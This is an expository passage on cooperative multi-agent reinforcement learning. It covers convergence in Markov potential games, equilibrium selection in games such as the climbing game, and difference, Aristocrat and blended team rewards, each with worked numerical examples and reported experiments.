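Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent policy-gradient learners come within ε of an equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² if they know their gradients exactly, or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. Halving the permitted error multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 64. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the exact-gradient bound to 1/ε by using natural policy gradient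 steps. The exact-gradient bound in *Gradient play in stochastic games* grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, whereas central control depends on their product. For ten robots with six actions each, the sum is 60 and the product is about 60 million. However, the central controller provably finds the best joint policy, while the independent learners only find an equilibrium.

These proofs assume that every agent sees the full state, stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and learns in very small steps. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents choosing among four locations, where too much crowding moved everyone into a worse state. All ten runs reached the same equilibrium, but they used steps thousands of times larger than the proofs allow. With even larger steps, the agents did not converge reliably.

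### Which rewards give this guarantee

A common reward always does. If every agent receives the same reward, Φ is simply the expected return that they share.

Garrido-Merchán gives a second sufficient structure, in which each agent's reward is a common reward plus a term that depends only on the state and that agent's own action, such as a penalty for battery use. This works in a one-step game, where Φ is the common reward plus all the agents' individual terms. It also works in longer tasks if the agents' actions do not affect the next state. It can fail when they do, as a repeated prisoner's dilemma from *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows.

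Two agents each cooperate or betray at every step. Each receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. These rewards have exactly the second structure, with a common part of −1, −3 or −5 for zero, one or two betrayals and an extra 3 for each agent that betrays. Both agents can see from the state whether they both cooperated on the previous step, so an agent can choose to cooperate only after mutual cooperation.

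Start in the cooperative state with a discount factor of 0.9. Agent 1 always betrays, and agent 2 follows the conditional policy. Now change one policy at a time:

| Change of policy | That agent's return before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 becomes conditional | −18 | −10 | 8 |
| Agent 2 always cooperates | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 always betrays | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 2 becomes conditional again | −30 | −21 | 9 |

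Both agents are back where they started, so if a potential function existed, it would have returned to its original value and the gains would add up to 0. They add up to 27, so no potential function exists. An agent's own term depends only on its own action, but its partner affects which states it encounters and therefore which actions it takes later.

Other conditions can restore the guarantee. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies self-driving cars whose rewards combine a term for each car's own driving, such as keeping to a desired speed, with penalties that apply equally to both cars in a collision. The game has a potential if each car's movement depends only on its own state and action. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) describes similar conditions from earlier work that also require each agent's policy to use only its own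 local state. Without that restriction, cars could react to one another, and each would again influence the others' later rewards.

Two robots carrying a box can't meet these conditions, because each robot's push moves the other's end of the box. If the designer adds a penalty for each robot's own battery use to their common reward, the robots may still learn well, but this proof no longer covers them.

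### Why an equilibrium can still be poor

With a common reward, Φ can have several peaks, and the agents' initial policies affect which one they reach. In the original lifting game, robots that take small gradient steps end up holding still if their initial probabilities of lifting add up to less than 1/3. *Gradient play in stochastic games* reports a larger example in which two agents choose between two networks. They earn 2 if both are in the first, 1 if both are in the second, and nothing if they are apart. This game has 13 equilibria in which any agent that deviates alone does strictly worse. Runs from different starting points ended in different equilibria with different total rewards. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how far the worst equilibrium of a Markov potential game can fall below the best joint policy.

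With other rewards, even the highest peak of Φ may be a poor result. The lifting game in which each robot loses 11 reward for lifting has a potential, because it is a one-step game in which each robot receives a common reward plus a term that depends only on its own action. Φ is −12 if both robots lift, −11 if one lifts and 2 if neither does, so independent learners that follow the gradient in small steps will reliably leave the box on the floor.

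## Getting agents to settle on the same good joint action

As the lifting game showed, agents with identical rewards can still miss the best outcome. Several joint actions may be equally good, and each agent may pick its part of a different one. Or an agent that tries its part of the best joint action alone may get such a low reward that the agents give up on that joint action early. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which equilibrium the agents end up in when there are several.

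### Ties between equally good actions

In the obstacle example from Buşoniu and colleagues, each robot can go left, straight on or right, and both receive the same value:

| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 left** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 straight** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Robot 1 right** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

A value of 0 means the robots break formation, and a negative value means a collision. Suppose both robots know the table and each tosses a coin to choose left or right. They pass the obstacle together half the time, break formation a quarter of the time and collide a quarter of the time. The average value is 2.5, instead of the 10 they would get by always passing together.

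Robots that know only their own past rewards start off worse. If its partner chooses evenly among the three actions, robot 1 averages 1.7 for left and −1.7 for right, while robot 2 averages the opposite. Robot 1 therefore begins to favour left and robot 2 right, which breaks the formation. Either robot could restore it by switching alone, but if both switch at once they collide.

A *social convention*, such as always passing on the left, can follow from an agreed order of robots and actions. Suppose both robots know that robot 1 comes before robot 2 and that the actions are ordered left, right, straight. Among the best joint actions, robot 1 looks for the one in which its own action comes earliest, finds left-left, and goes left. Robot 2 can work this out and goes left as well. If the robots can communicate, they only need to know who comes first. Robot 1 then picks either side and announces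 it. The designer can also assign roles that remove some actions beforehand, for example by forbidding robot 1 to go right. But conventions work only if the robots have learned the same values, which they may not have done if their sensors disagree.

### Why the best action can look bad

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the *climbing game*. It has a single best joint action, so there is no tie to break, and learners still miss it. Both agents receive the same reward:

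| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first, each agent's partner acts roughly at random. If the partner chooses each action a third of the time, agent 1 earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. Agent 2's averages, which come from the columns, are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore prefer c, although only a can lead to the reward of 11.

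They therefore start by choosing c together, for a reward of 5. Agent 1 still explores occasionally and finds that b earns 6 while agent 2 keeps choosing c, so it switches to b. Agent 2's best response to b is also b, which raises the reward to 7. They stay there because an agent that now tries a alone receives −30. If the partner never chooses c, a is better than b only when the partner chooses a more than 47% of the time.

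This is relative overgeneralisation, and c is the action that does tolerably well whatever the partner chooses. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, point out that it can occur only when each agent has at least three actions, which may be why the small test problems common in MARL rarely showed it.

Giving agents more information does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. These agents did not do much better, because they still weighted the values by how often their partner had chosen each action. Similarly, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in this game a centralised critic with joint information gives each agent the same expected policy update as a separate critic would.

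### Learning rules that allow for a partner's mistakes

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, uses *optimistic updates*. An agent raises its estimate of an action when the result is better than expected and ignores all worse results. In a one-step game the update is

$$Q_i(a_i) \leftarrow \max\{Q_i(a_i),\, r\}$$

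The estimate for each action becomes the highest reward that action has earned. In the climbing game, action a's estimate rises to 11 the first time both agents choose a, and later rewards of −30 do not lower the estimate.

The method also breaks ties by keeping the current action until another has a strictly higher value. If the obstacle robots first succeed by going left, both keep going left, even after they learn that going right is also worth 10. According to Buşoniu and colleagues, the agents provably reach a best joint policy if the task is deterministic, rewards are positive and estimates start at zero.

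*Hysteretic Q-Learning*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, introduces *hysteretic learning*, which gives bad results less weight rather than ignoring them. The agent uses one learning rate when the reward exceeds its estimate and a smaller one when the reward falls below it. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.01 and its estimate for action a is 5. A reward of 11 raises the estimate by 0.6, and a reward of −30 lowers it by 0.35. Ordinary Q-learning with a rate of 0.1 would lower it by 3.5.

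*Lenient learning* starts out optimistic and gradually becomes ordinary averaging. In Wei and Luke's algorithm, each action has a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses the action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate of the action's value. It learns from a lower reward with probability $1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)}$, where the designer sets θ. With θ = 1, that probability is 2% at first, 39% after about 640 choices of the action, and almost 100% after 1,300. By then the partner should regularly be choosing its part of the good joint action, so the agent's average reward for choosing its own part should be high.

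Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) introduced the *frequency heuristic*, or FMQ, in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. The agent keeps the ordinary average for each action but adds a bonus to it when choosing what to do. The bonus is the highest reward the action has earned, times the share of attempts that earned it, times a weight. If the partner acts at random, action *a* earns its highest reward, 11, a third of the time, so a weight of 10 gives it a bonus of about 37.

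The next table shows the values these rules give in the climbing game when the partner picks each of the three actions with equal probability. Each cell gives agent 1's value, then agent 2's. The hysteretic values are those at which expected increases and decreases cancel out.

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −6.3, −6.3 | −5.7, −7.7 | 1.7, 3.7 |
| Optimistic | 11, 11 | 7, 7 | 5, 6 |
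| Hysteretic, rates 0.1 and 0.01 | 6.7, 6.7 | 4.8, 3.3 | 4.2, 5.4 |
| Frequency heuristic, weight 10 | 30.3, 30.3 | 17.7, 15.7 | 18.3, 23.7 |

Lenient learning begins close to the optimistic row. Under every rule except the ordinary average, both agents prefer a from the start.

Experimental results match these calculations. Matignon and colleagues ran 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds each. Ordinary Q-learners ended on the best joint action in 12.1% of trials, optimistic learners in 95.8%, hysteretic learners in 99.5% and FMQ learners in 99.8%. Optimistic learners succeeded in only 50.6% of trials in the *penalty game*, which has two best joint actions and penalises agents for mixing them. These learners did not use the rule of keeping the current action. When Wei and Luke included it, optimistic learners solved a milder version of the penalty game in all 10,000 runs.

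Optimistic updates also work with neural networks. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), a version of MAPPO with optimistic updates reached the best joint action in the climbing game, while the same method without them settled on a worse one.

### Where optimism fails

An optimistic learner assumes that its partner's action caused a low reward and that a high reward can be repeated. Both assumptions can be false when rewards are random. Wei and Luke tested two random versions of the climbing game that keep the average reward for each joint action the same. In the partly random version, choosing b together gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. An optimistic learner values b at 14 and prefers it to a, which is worth 11. In the fully random version, every joint action has two possible rewards.

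| Rule | Original game | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Optimistic | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Frequency heuristic | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 |
| Lenient | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The figures are the number of runs, out of 10,000, that found the best joint action after Wei and Luke had tuned each method for each game. The optimistic learners' 28% in the partly random game may be little more than luck. Tuning had switched off their exploration, so they probably kept the first joint action that gave a positive reward. If they were equally likely to try each joint action until then, they would settle on the best one in two cases out of seven, or 29%.

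The frequency heuristic works when the game is partly random because b yields 14 only half as often as a yields 11. In the fully random game, choosing a together yields the top reward of 12 only half of the time. With a weight of 10, this lowers the bonus for a from 37 to 20, and both agents prefer c.

Lenient learning is the most robust method, but it is slow and its success depends on the partner. A lenient learner paired with an ordinary Q-learner on the original game reached the best joint action in 27 of 10,000 runs. Wei and Luke did not tune the partner for these mixed pairs, which may explain some of the drop.

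### Choosing the joint action together

Agents that know the value of every joint action and can communicate could simply pick the highest. In the climbing game this means finding the 11 among nine entries, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents. A *coordination graph* makes the search manageable when the team's value is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents. Buşoniu and colleagues give an example with four agents:

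$$Q = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_1,a_3) + Q_3(a_3,a_4)$$

Agent 4 interacts directly only with agent 3, so the team first finds agent 4's best reply to each action of agent 3. It adds the values of these replies to $Q_2$ and finds agent 3's best action for each action of agent 1. It then finds agent 2's best reply to each action of agent 1 and picks the best action for agent 1. With three actions each, the team looks up 27 local values instead of comparing 81 joint actions.

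A sum of pairwise terms does not work if success depends on all agents at once. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a climbing game for n agents that pays n if all choose the first action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if none do. With three or more agents, no sum of pairwise terms reproduces these payoffs exactly. In the experiments, a network that treated every joint action separately could not learn the values in the available time, while the factored networks ranked the suboptimal joint actions correctly.

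### What a change of reward can do

The designer can also change the game, for example by reducing the penalty for miscoordination. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game in which two agents receive 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. An agent does best to choose A only if its partner chooses A more than 2/5 of the time, but a partner picking at random among three actions chooses it only 1/3 of the time. Reducing the penalty from 6 to 2 would lower the threshold to 2/7, so A would look best from the start. Claus and Boutilier found the same tendency in the penalty game, where agents reached a best joint action more often as the penalty approached zero.

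In the climbing game, softening the penalties is not enough. If both entries of −30 become 0, agent 1 averages 4.3 from b against a random partner and only 3.7 from a. It still moves to b, and agent 2's best response is to play b too. If only the best payoff changes, it has to rise from 11 to more than 41 before both agents prefer a at the start. Removing the penalties as well lowers that threshold to 13.

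Raising the reward for both robots passing the obstacle on the left from 10 to 11 breaks the tie with passing on the right only if the robots know the reward for every pair of actions. If robot 2 learns only the average reward of each of its actions against a partner that acts at random, it will prefer right until the reward for both passing on the left exceeds 20.

The altered reward can be temporary. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) first train agents on easier versions of a task, made by adjusting its reward function, and then transfer the learned values and stored experience to the real task. They report that this overcame severe relative overgeneralisation with three learning algorithms. In the climbing game, agents that had learned to choose action a together would keep doing so once the penalties were restored, because neither gains by switching actions alone.

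### Steering one agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving only one agent, the target, an extra reward for some desired behaviour, such as following a convention, on top of the task reward that all agents receive. The other agents adapt to the target. An added network module, the "pre-policy", takes the target's observations and a measure of the desired behaviour, and passes its output to the target's value function or critic.

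In the obstacle example, giving robot 1 a bonus of 1 for going left would favour left, but both robots passing on the right would remain an equilibrium. With a bonus above 10, left is robot 1's best action whatever robot 2 does, so robot 2's best response is also to go left. The bonus must apply only at this obstacle, or robot 1 may go left where only the right side is open.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. In Hanabi, the secondary reward measured how well the agents followed a convention that human players use. Over five random seeds, intervening on one agent gave about the same task performance as intervening on all agents, and better performance on the secondary goal. Using the secondary reward without the pre-policy module also produced the desired behaviour,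 but task performance was notably worse. In both environments, independent learners with the intervention performed about as well as methods with centralised training.

The evidence that the method selects a better equilibrium is weaker. Agents trained with other methods scored low on the Hanabi convention, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they were probably stuck in inferior equilibria. But these agents were not rewarded for following that convention and could have developed another. The method also needs a designer who knows which behaviour to encourage and how the agents influence each other. Its theory assumes that the preferred equilibrium already earns the maximum task reward, so the secondary goal only affects which of the equally good solutions the agents settle on.

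### When the changed reward has a different best outcome

Other reward changes can make a different outcome best. Suppose the agents in the climbing game are robots, and each carries out b by accident 10% of the time when it intends a. With the original payoffs, a pair that intends a earns 0.81 × 11 − 0.18 × 30 + 0.01 × 7, or about 3.6 on average, while a pair that intends b earns 7. If the designer removes the penalties to help the robots learn, intending a averages 9.0 under the new rewards and replaces b as the best plan. Restoring the penalties afterwards does not bring the robots back to b, because a robot that switches to b alone does even worse. Potential-based shaping adds rewards without changing which policies are best. With any other change, the designer has to compare the candidate solutions on the original team score G, including the mistakes the agents will make in use.

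## Choosing whom to reward: the team, the individual or the contribution

Most of the reward changes so far altered the size of the reward for a joint action. The designer can also choose whether each agent's reward measures the whole team's results, the agent's own results, or the difference the agent made to the team's results.

Suppose three agents can each stand at one of three sites, A, B and C, and the team score G is the number of distinct sites they cover. Agents 1 and 2 are both at A and agent 3 is at B, so G is 2. A team reward gives every agent G. A simple local reward gives 1 to any agent that is standing at a site. The difference reward is G minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

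$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

If either agent 1 or agent 2 were missing, the other would still cover A and the score would stay at 2, so each has a difference reward of 0. If agent 3 were missing, the score would fall to 1, so its difference reward is 1.

| Reward | Agent 1, at A | Agent 2, at A | Agent 3, at B | Agent 2, if it moves to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
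| Local | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The local reward gives agent 2 no reason to leave A, although it is redundant there. The team and difference rewards both rise by 1 if agent 2 moves to C. But if agent 3 moves from B to A on the same step, G stays at 2, so the team reward doesn't reflect the benefit of agent 2's move. Agent 2's difference reward still rises from 0 to 1, because without agent 2 the team would now cover only A.

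Agent 1 has the same incentive to move to C. If both move at once, they leave A empty, G stays at 2, and each still receives 0. The difference reward makes C attractive to a redundant agent but doesn't determine which of the two should move, so the team still needs a convention or slow updates.

### Factoredness and learnability

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which reward functions lead to a high team score when capable learners pursue them, without anyone modelling the whole system in detail. Wong and colleagues were still asking much the same question in 2022. Wolpert and Tumer's answer, later known as the theory of collectives, rests on two properties of a reward.

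A reward is *factored* if, when the other agents' behaviour is fixed, a change in one agent's behaviour raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. An agent with a factored reward can therefore never gain by lowering G. The team reward is factored by definition, but the local reward above is not, because agent 2's move to C raises G and leaves agent 2's reward at 1.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, point out that rewards that add up to G need not be factored. Suppose site A is worth 6 and sites B and C are worth 2 each, and agents at the same site share its value equally. Agents 1 and 2 are at A, earning 3 each, and B is also occupied. If agent 2 moved to C, G would rise from 8 to 10, but agent 2's reward would fall from 3 to 2, so it stays at A.

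*Learnability* measures how far a reward depends on the agent's own action and how far on everyone else's. In a 1999 version of the theory it is a ratio of sensitivities:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

Here $g_i$ is agent i's reward. The team reward usually has low learnability in a large team, because many other agents' actions affect it.

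Now subtract from G any term that does not depend on agent i's action. When agent i changes its action, that term stays the same and cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The reward is therefore still factored. In a one-step task, this equation also defines a potential game whose potential is G, so independent learners taking small gradient steps raise the team score. They can still get stuck at a poor local maximum. In the lifting game, G is the 10, 0 or 2 that the two robots share. If holding still counts as absence, a robot that starts lifting alone gets a difference reward of 0 − 2 = −2, so it learns to keep holding still.

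*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that the subtraction leaves the numerator of the learnability ratio unchanged and usually shrinks the denominator. With the ten agents that each add 0 or 1 to the team reward, subtracting the total without agent i removes the variation due to the other nine and leaves what agent i added. The subtraction does not help when the agents' effects are inseparable. If a box rises only when every robot lifts, removing any one robot always makes the score 0, so the difference reward equals the team reward.

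Tumer and Wolpert state in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that a reward generally cannot be factored and have infinite learnability for every agent. In the sites example, infinite learnability would mean that agent 2's reward depends only on its own choice. But moving from A to C raises G when A has a spare agent and C is empty, and lowers G when agent 2 is alone at A and C already has someone, so a reward that ignores the other agents cannot rise and fall with G in both cases.

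Difference rewards are harder to calculate in longer tasks because an action also affects later steps. Suppose agent 1 blocks a corridor on one step, which keeps agent 3 from reaching B on the next. If the designer calculates the next step's difference reward by removing only agent 1's current action, B is empty in both terms and agent 1 is not penalised for the blockage. Wolpert and Tumer therefore have the subtracted term cancel everything the action affected, which they call its *effect set*. Designers usually have to estimate that set, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

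### What to subtract

Removing the agent is one case of the *Wonderful Life utility*, which subtracts from G the score the team would get if the agent's action were replaced with a fixed default. Wolpert and Tumer named it after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. The *Aristocrat utility* instead subtracts the average score over all the actions the agent might have taken. With the other agents at A and B, G is 2 if agent 2 is at A, 2 if it is at B and 3 if it is at C, an average of 7/3 if each is equally likely. Its Aristocrat utilities are therefore −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, compared with Wonderful Life utilities of 0, 0 and 1.

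The gaps between actions are the same under both utilities, so the same actions score best. The Aristocrat version also removes whatever the agent's possible actions have in common, and under mild approximations it has the highest learnability of any factored reward of this form. Tumer and Wolpert tested it around 2003 on agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, to bring the group's average error close to zero. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each. Agents with the team reward struggled to learn. Those with the Aristocrat utility did best, and at 1,000 agents they outperformed a greedy search by up to a factor of twenty. The average used in the Aristocrat utility can be hard to calculate, which is the main reason for using a fixed default instead.

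Any fixed default keeps the reward factored, but some work much better than others. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, also from about 2003, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people who each chose three of four music formats. A default of choosing all four formats did better by over two orders of magnitude than a default of choosing none, which is the obvious way to represent an absent person. This is probably because choosing four formats is closer to choosing three, so the subtraction cancels more of what the other people contribute.

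### Crowded bars and congested networks

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compares three rewards for 168 agents that each pick one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team reward $G$, and this amount is highest when $x = 6$. The agents learn from $G$, from an equal share of their night's value, or from the Wonderful Life reward.

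In a typical run, G after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the Wonderful Life reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. It cannot last under equal shares, because an agent that leaves the crowded night for a quieter one raises its own share from almost nothing to 0.31, even though the move lowers G by about 0.03. The Wonderful Life reward for that move is −0.03, so the agent has no reason to make it. Agents given the team reward eventually reached the optimum, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those given the Wonderful Life reward. The optimum is very bad for the 132 agents on the crowded night, and the Wonderful Life reward promotes it because this G gives no weight to fairness.

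Networks produce a similar conflict, known as *Braess' paradox*, in which a new link makes everyone's journey slower. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, six travellers have two routes between two towns. Each route has one stretch with a delay of 10x and one with a delay of 50 + x, where x is the number of travellers on that stretch. With three travellers on each route, everyone's total delay is 83. A new road with a delay of 10 + x then links the two 10x stretches. At equilibrium, two travellers take each of the three routes, and everyone's total delay rises to 92.

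No traveller wants to give up the short cut, because switching to an old route would raise their own cost from 92 to 93. The difference reward compares the total cost with and without a given traveller. The total for all six is 552, and it would be 399 without one of those on the short cut, so that traveller adds 153. On an old route the same traveller would add only 125. The difference reward therefore makes switching worthwhile, and the switch cuts the total cost by 28.

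Wolpert and Tumer tested this idea around 2002 on simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. Conventional routers, which had ideal knowledge of current costs, sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. Learning routers were trained with an approximate Wonderful Life reward. On the network from the traveller example, with a load of four, adding the link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 with conventional routers and from 72.3 to 73.4 with learning routers. Across all the networks, costs were up to 32% higher with conventional routing.

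These results overstate how well the learning routers performed on their own. A second program with full knowledge of the network's loads made about half of their decisions, to imitate a better learning algorithm. Without that help, the learning routers did no better than conventional routing on this network and worse on a larger one. The experiments are stronger evidence for the choice of reward than for simple learners' ability to use it.

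### One extra simulation per agent

The bar problem has a formula for G, so recalculating G without one agent takes almost no compute. When G comes from a simulator, the designer may have to run the simulator again for every agent. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) calculated G with FACET, a NASA simulator of US air traffic. Each agent controlled a point on the aircraft's flight plans and set how many miles apart approaching aircraft had to stay. G was a negative score combining delay and congestion. With 20 agents, each episode took 21 simulations, one with everyone's actions and one for each agent's difference reward.

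They also found a faster estimate. The slow part of the simulation is counting the aircraft in each sector, while turning the counts into a score takes microseconds. Each agent therefore keeps the average counts for every separation it has tried. To estimate the counts under a default action, it takes the actual counts, subtracts the average for its current choice and adds the overall average. This assumes that the agents' effects on the counts are roughly additive, which is reasonable when each aircraft passes through only one agent's area.

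The table gives results for 300 aircraft and two congested regions, averaged over 30 trials. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Simulations | Episodes | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Difference reward, calculated in full | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Difference reward, estimated | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Difference reward, calculated in full | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |

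With the same number of simulations, the fully calculated difference reward beat the team reward after only 100 episodes of learning. The estimate did better still, and nearly matched the result that took 21 times as many simulations. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let the agents delay departures and reroute aircraft, and report up to 80% less congestion than with a team reward.

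Agents that do not know how G is calculated can learn a local approximation of it, as Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues propose in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*. In other methods, including COMA and those based on Shapley values, the learning algorithm estimates contributions.

### Partners that are exploring

A difference reward still depends on what an agent's partners do, including the random actions they must try in order to learn. In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015), agents chose random actions 10% of the time while learning. When the experimenters then fixed the policies and varied the share of random actions, the team did best with about 10% and worse with none, because the agents had learned to compensate for randomness that would be absent in use.

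HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, proposed a remedy called CLEAN, for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise. Every agent takes the action it currently thinks best, and explores only by calculation. It picks an alternative action $c_i$ and works out how the score would have changed:

$$C_i = G(c_i, a_{-i}) - G(\mathbf{a})$$

In the site example, agent 2 stays at A and calculates that going to C would have added 3 − 2 = 1. It then learns from that result as if it had moved.

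HolmesParker and colleagues tested CLEAN rewards on a task in which all the agents' actions must sum to a target. With 1,000 agents, CLEAN rewards scored close to the maximum and about five times as high as difference rewards. The task is an extreme case because every agent's random action shifts the same total.

CLEAN rewards also need a formula for the team score, G, and knowledge of everyone's actions. Colby and colleagues replaced both with a broadcast of the team score. Each agent keeps a running average of that score for each of its own actions and compares the averages. Colby and colleagues report up to 95% of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards with 99% less information about the system. But in the version for simple tasks, an agent updates the average only for the action it took, so its estimate for an action it has never taken stays at the starting value.

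### When one agent alone achieves nothing

Simulated Mars rovers are a standard test for these rewards. In the basic task, only the closest observation of each point of interest counts, so the rovers should spread out, like the agents at the three sites. The harder version requires several rovers to observe a point at the same time. If a point worth 10 needs three rovers and only one is there, G is 0 with or without that rover, so its difference reward is also 0 and it gets no signal that it has found a good place.

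Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, addressed this by adding imaginary partners instead of removing the agent. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, give the formula:

$$D^{++}(i,n) = \frac{G(\mathbf{z} \text{ with } n \text{ copies of agent } i) - G(\mathbf{z})}{n}$$

Here **z** is the state of the whole team. One copy is not enough to complete the observation, but two copies raise G to 10, so the lone rover receives 10/2 = 5. If a second real rover arrives, one copy is enough and each of them receives 10. With three rovers present, removing any one would lower G by 10, and the algorithm goes back to the ordinary difference reward, which is also 10.

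This reward is not factored, because a rover can raise its own reward while lowering G. Suppose a rover leaves a complete group of three at that point and goes alone to a point worth 30 that also needs three. Its reward rises from 10 to 30/2 = 15, while G falls from 10 to 0. The reward leads to coordination at the new point only if other rovers follow.

Copies also make poor partners when a point needs different kinds of rover. Dixit and colleagues had each agent learn which types of imaginary partner tended to complete an observation. In a test with 10 rovers and 18 points that each needed three observers, this beat choosing partner types at random by over 40%. The original D++ failed to produce coordination. Another approach uses a learned estimate to divide the credit for an episode among its individual actions. In *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, Rockefeller,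 Khadka and Tumer (2020) report that only teams using such estimates learned the tightly coupled tasks.

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to exploration. Its agents trained with MAPPO and received a team reward at the end of each episode and a bonus at every step. The bonus compares how likely an agent's new observation is, given its teammates' observations, with how likely its previous observation would have been. Agents with this bonus earned substantially higher returns than agents whose bonus rewarded the novelty of their own observations, and combining the two bonuses worked better still.

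The reason the bonus helps is less clear. Aydeniz and colleagues describe it as favouring observations that fit with what teammates see, but their algorithm reverses its sign, so the agent receives a larger bonus when its new observation is the rarer one. The comparison also involves observations rather than team scores, so it does not show whether the large advantages of difference rewards in older experiments, most of which used very simple learners, would hold with current algorithms.

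### Blending individual and team rewards

A designer can also mix an agent's own reward with the team's. The best-known case is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It controlled five heroes, each of which earned individual rewards for things like collecting gold. A parameter called *team spirit*, written τ, set how much of these rewards the heroes shared:

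$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is hero i's own reward and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over all five. If one hero earns 10 and the others nothing, the average is 2. With τ = 0 the hero keeps all 10, with τ = 0.5 it receives 6 and the others 1 each, and with τ = 1 everyone receives 2. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the system described raising τ from 0 to 1 during training. The reasoning was that a low τ gives each hero a clearer signal while it learns basic skills, and τ = 1 matches what the designers want from the team.

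The schedule moves from high learnability towards factoredness. In the example where A is worth 6 and the other sites 2, agent 2's own share falls by 1 if it moves to C, while the team average rises by 2/3. The blended reward therefore increases with the move only if τ is above 0.6. Below that, the agents would settle on the wrong arrangement however long they trained. Even τ = 1 helps only if the individual rewards add up to something like G. The first local reward is 1 at any site, so the average is always 1 and no value of τ would give an agent an incentive to move.

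In practice, sharing rewards more widely can make agents do worse. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) mixed each agent's own reward with the rewards of its two-agent team and the whole group of six. The agents played Cleanup, a game in which some must clean a river so that apples grow for others to pick. Rewards fell when the agents put too much weight on the whole group. Agents that put most weight on their two-agent team did well, whether or not they kept a 20% weight on their own reward. In the best division of labour, two agents cleaned and four picked apples.

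## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

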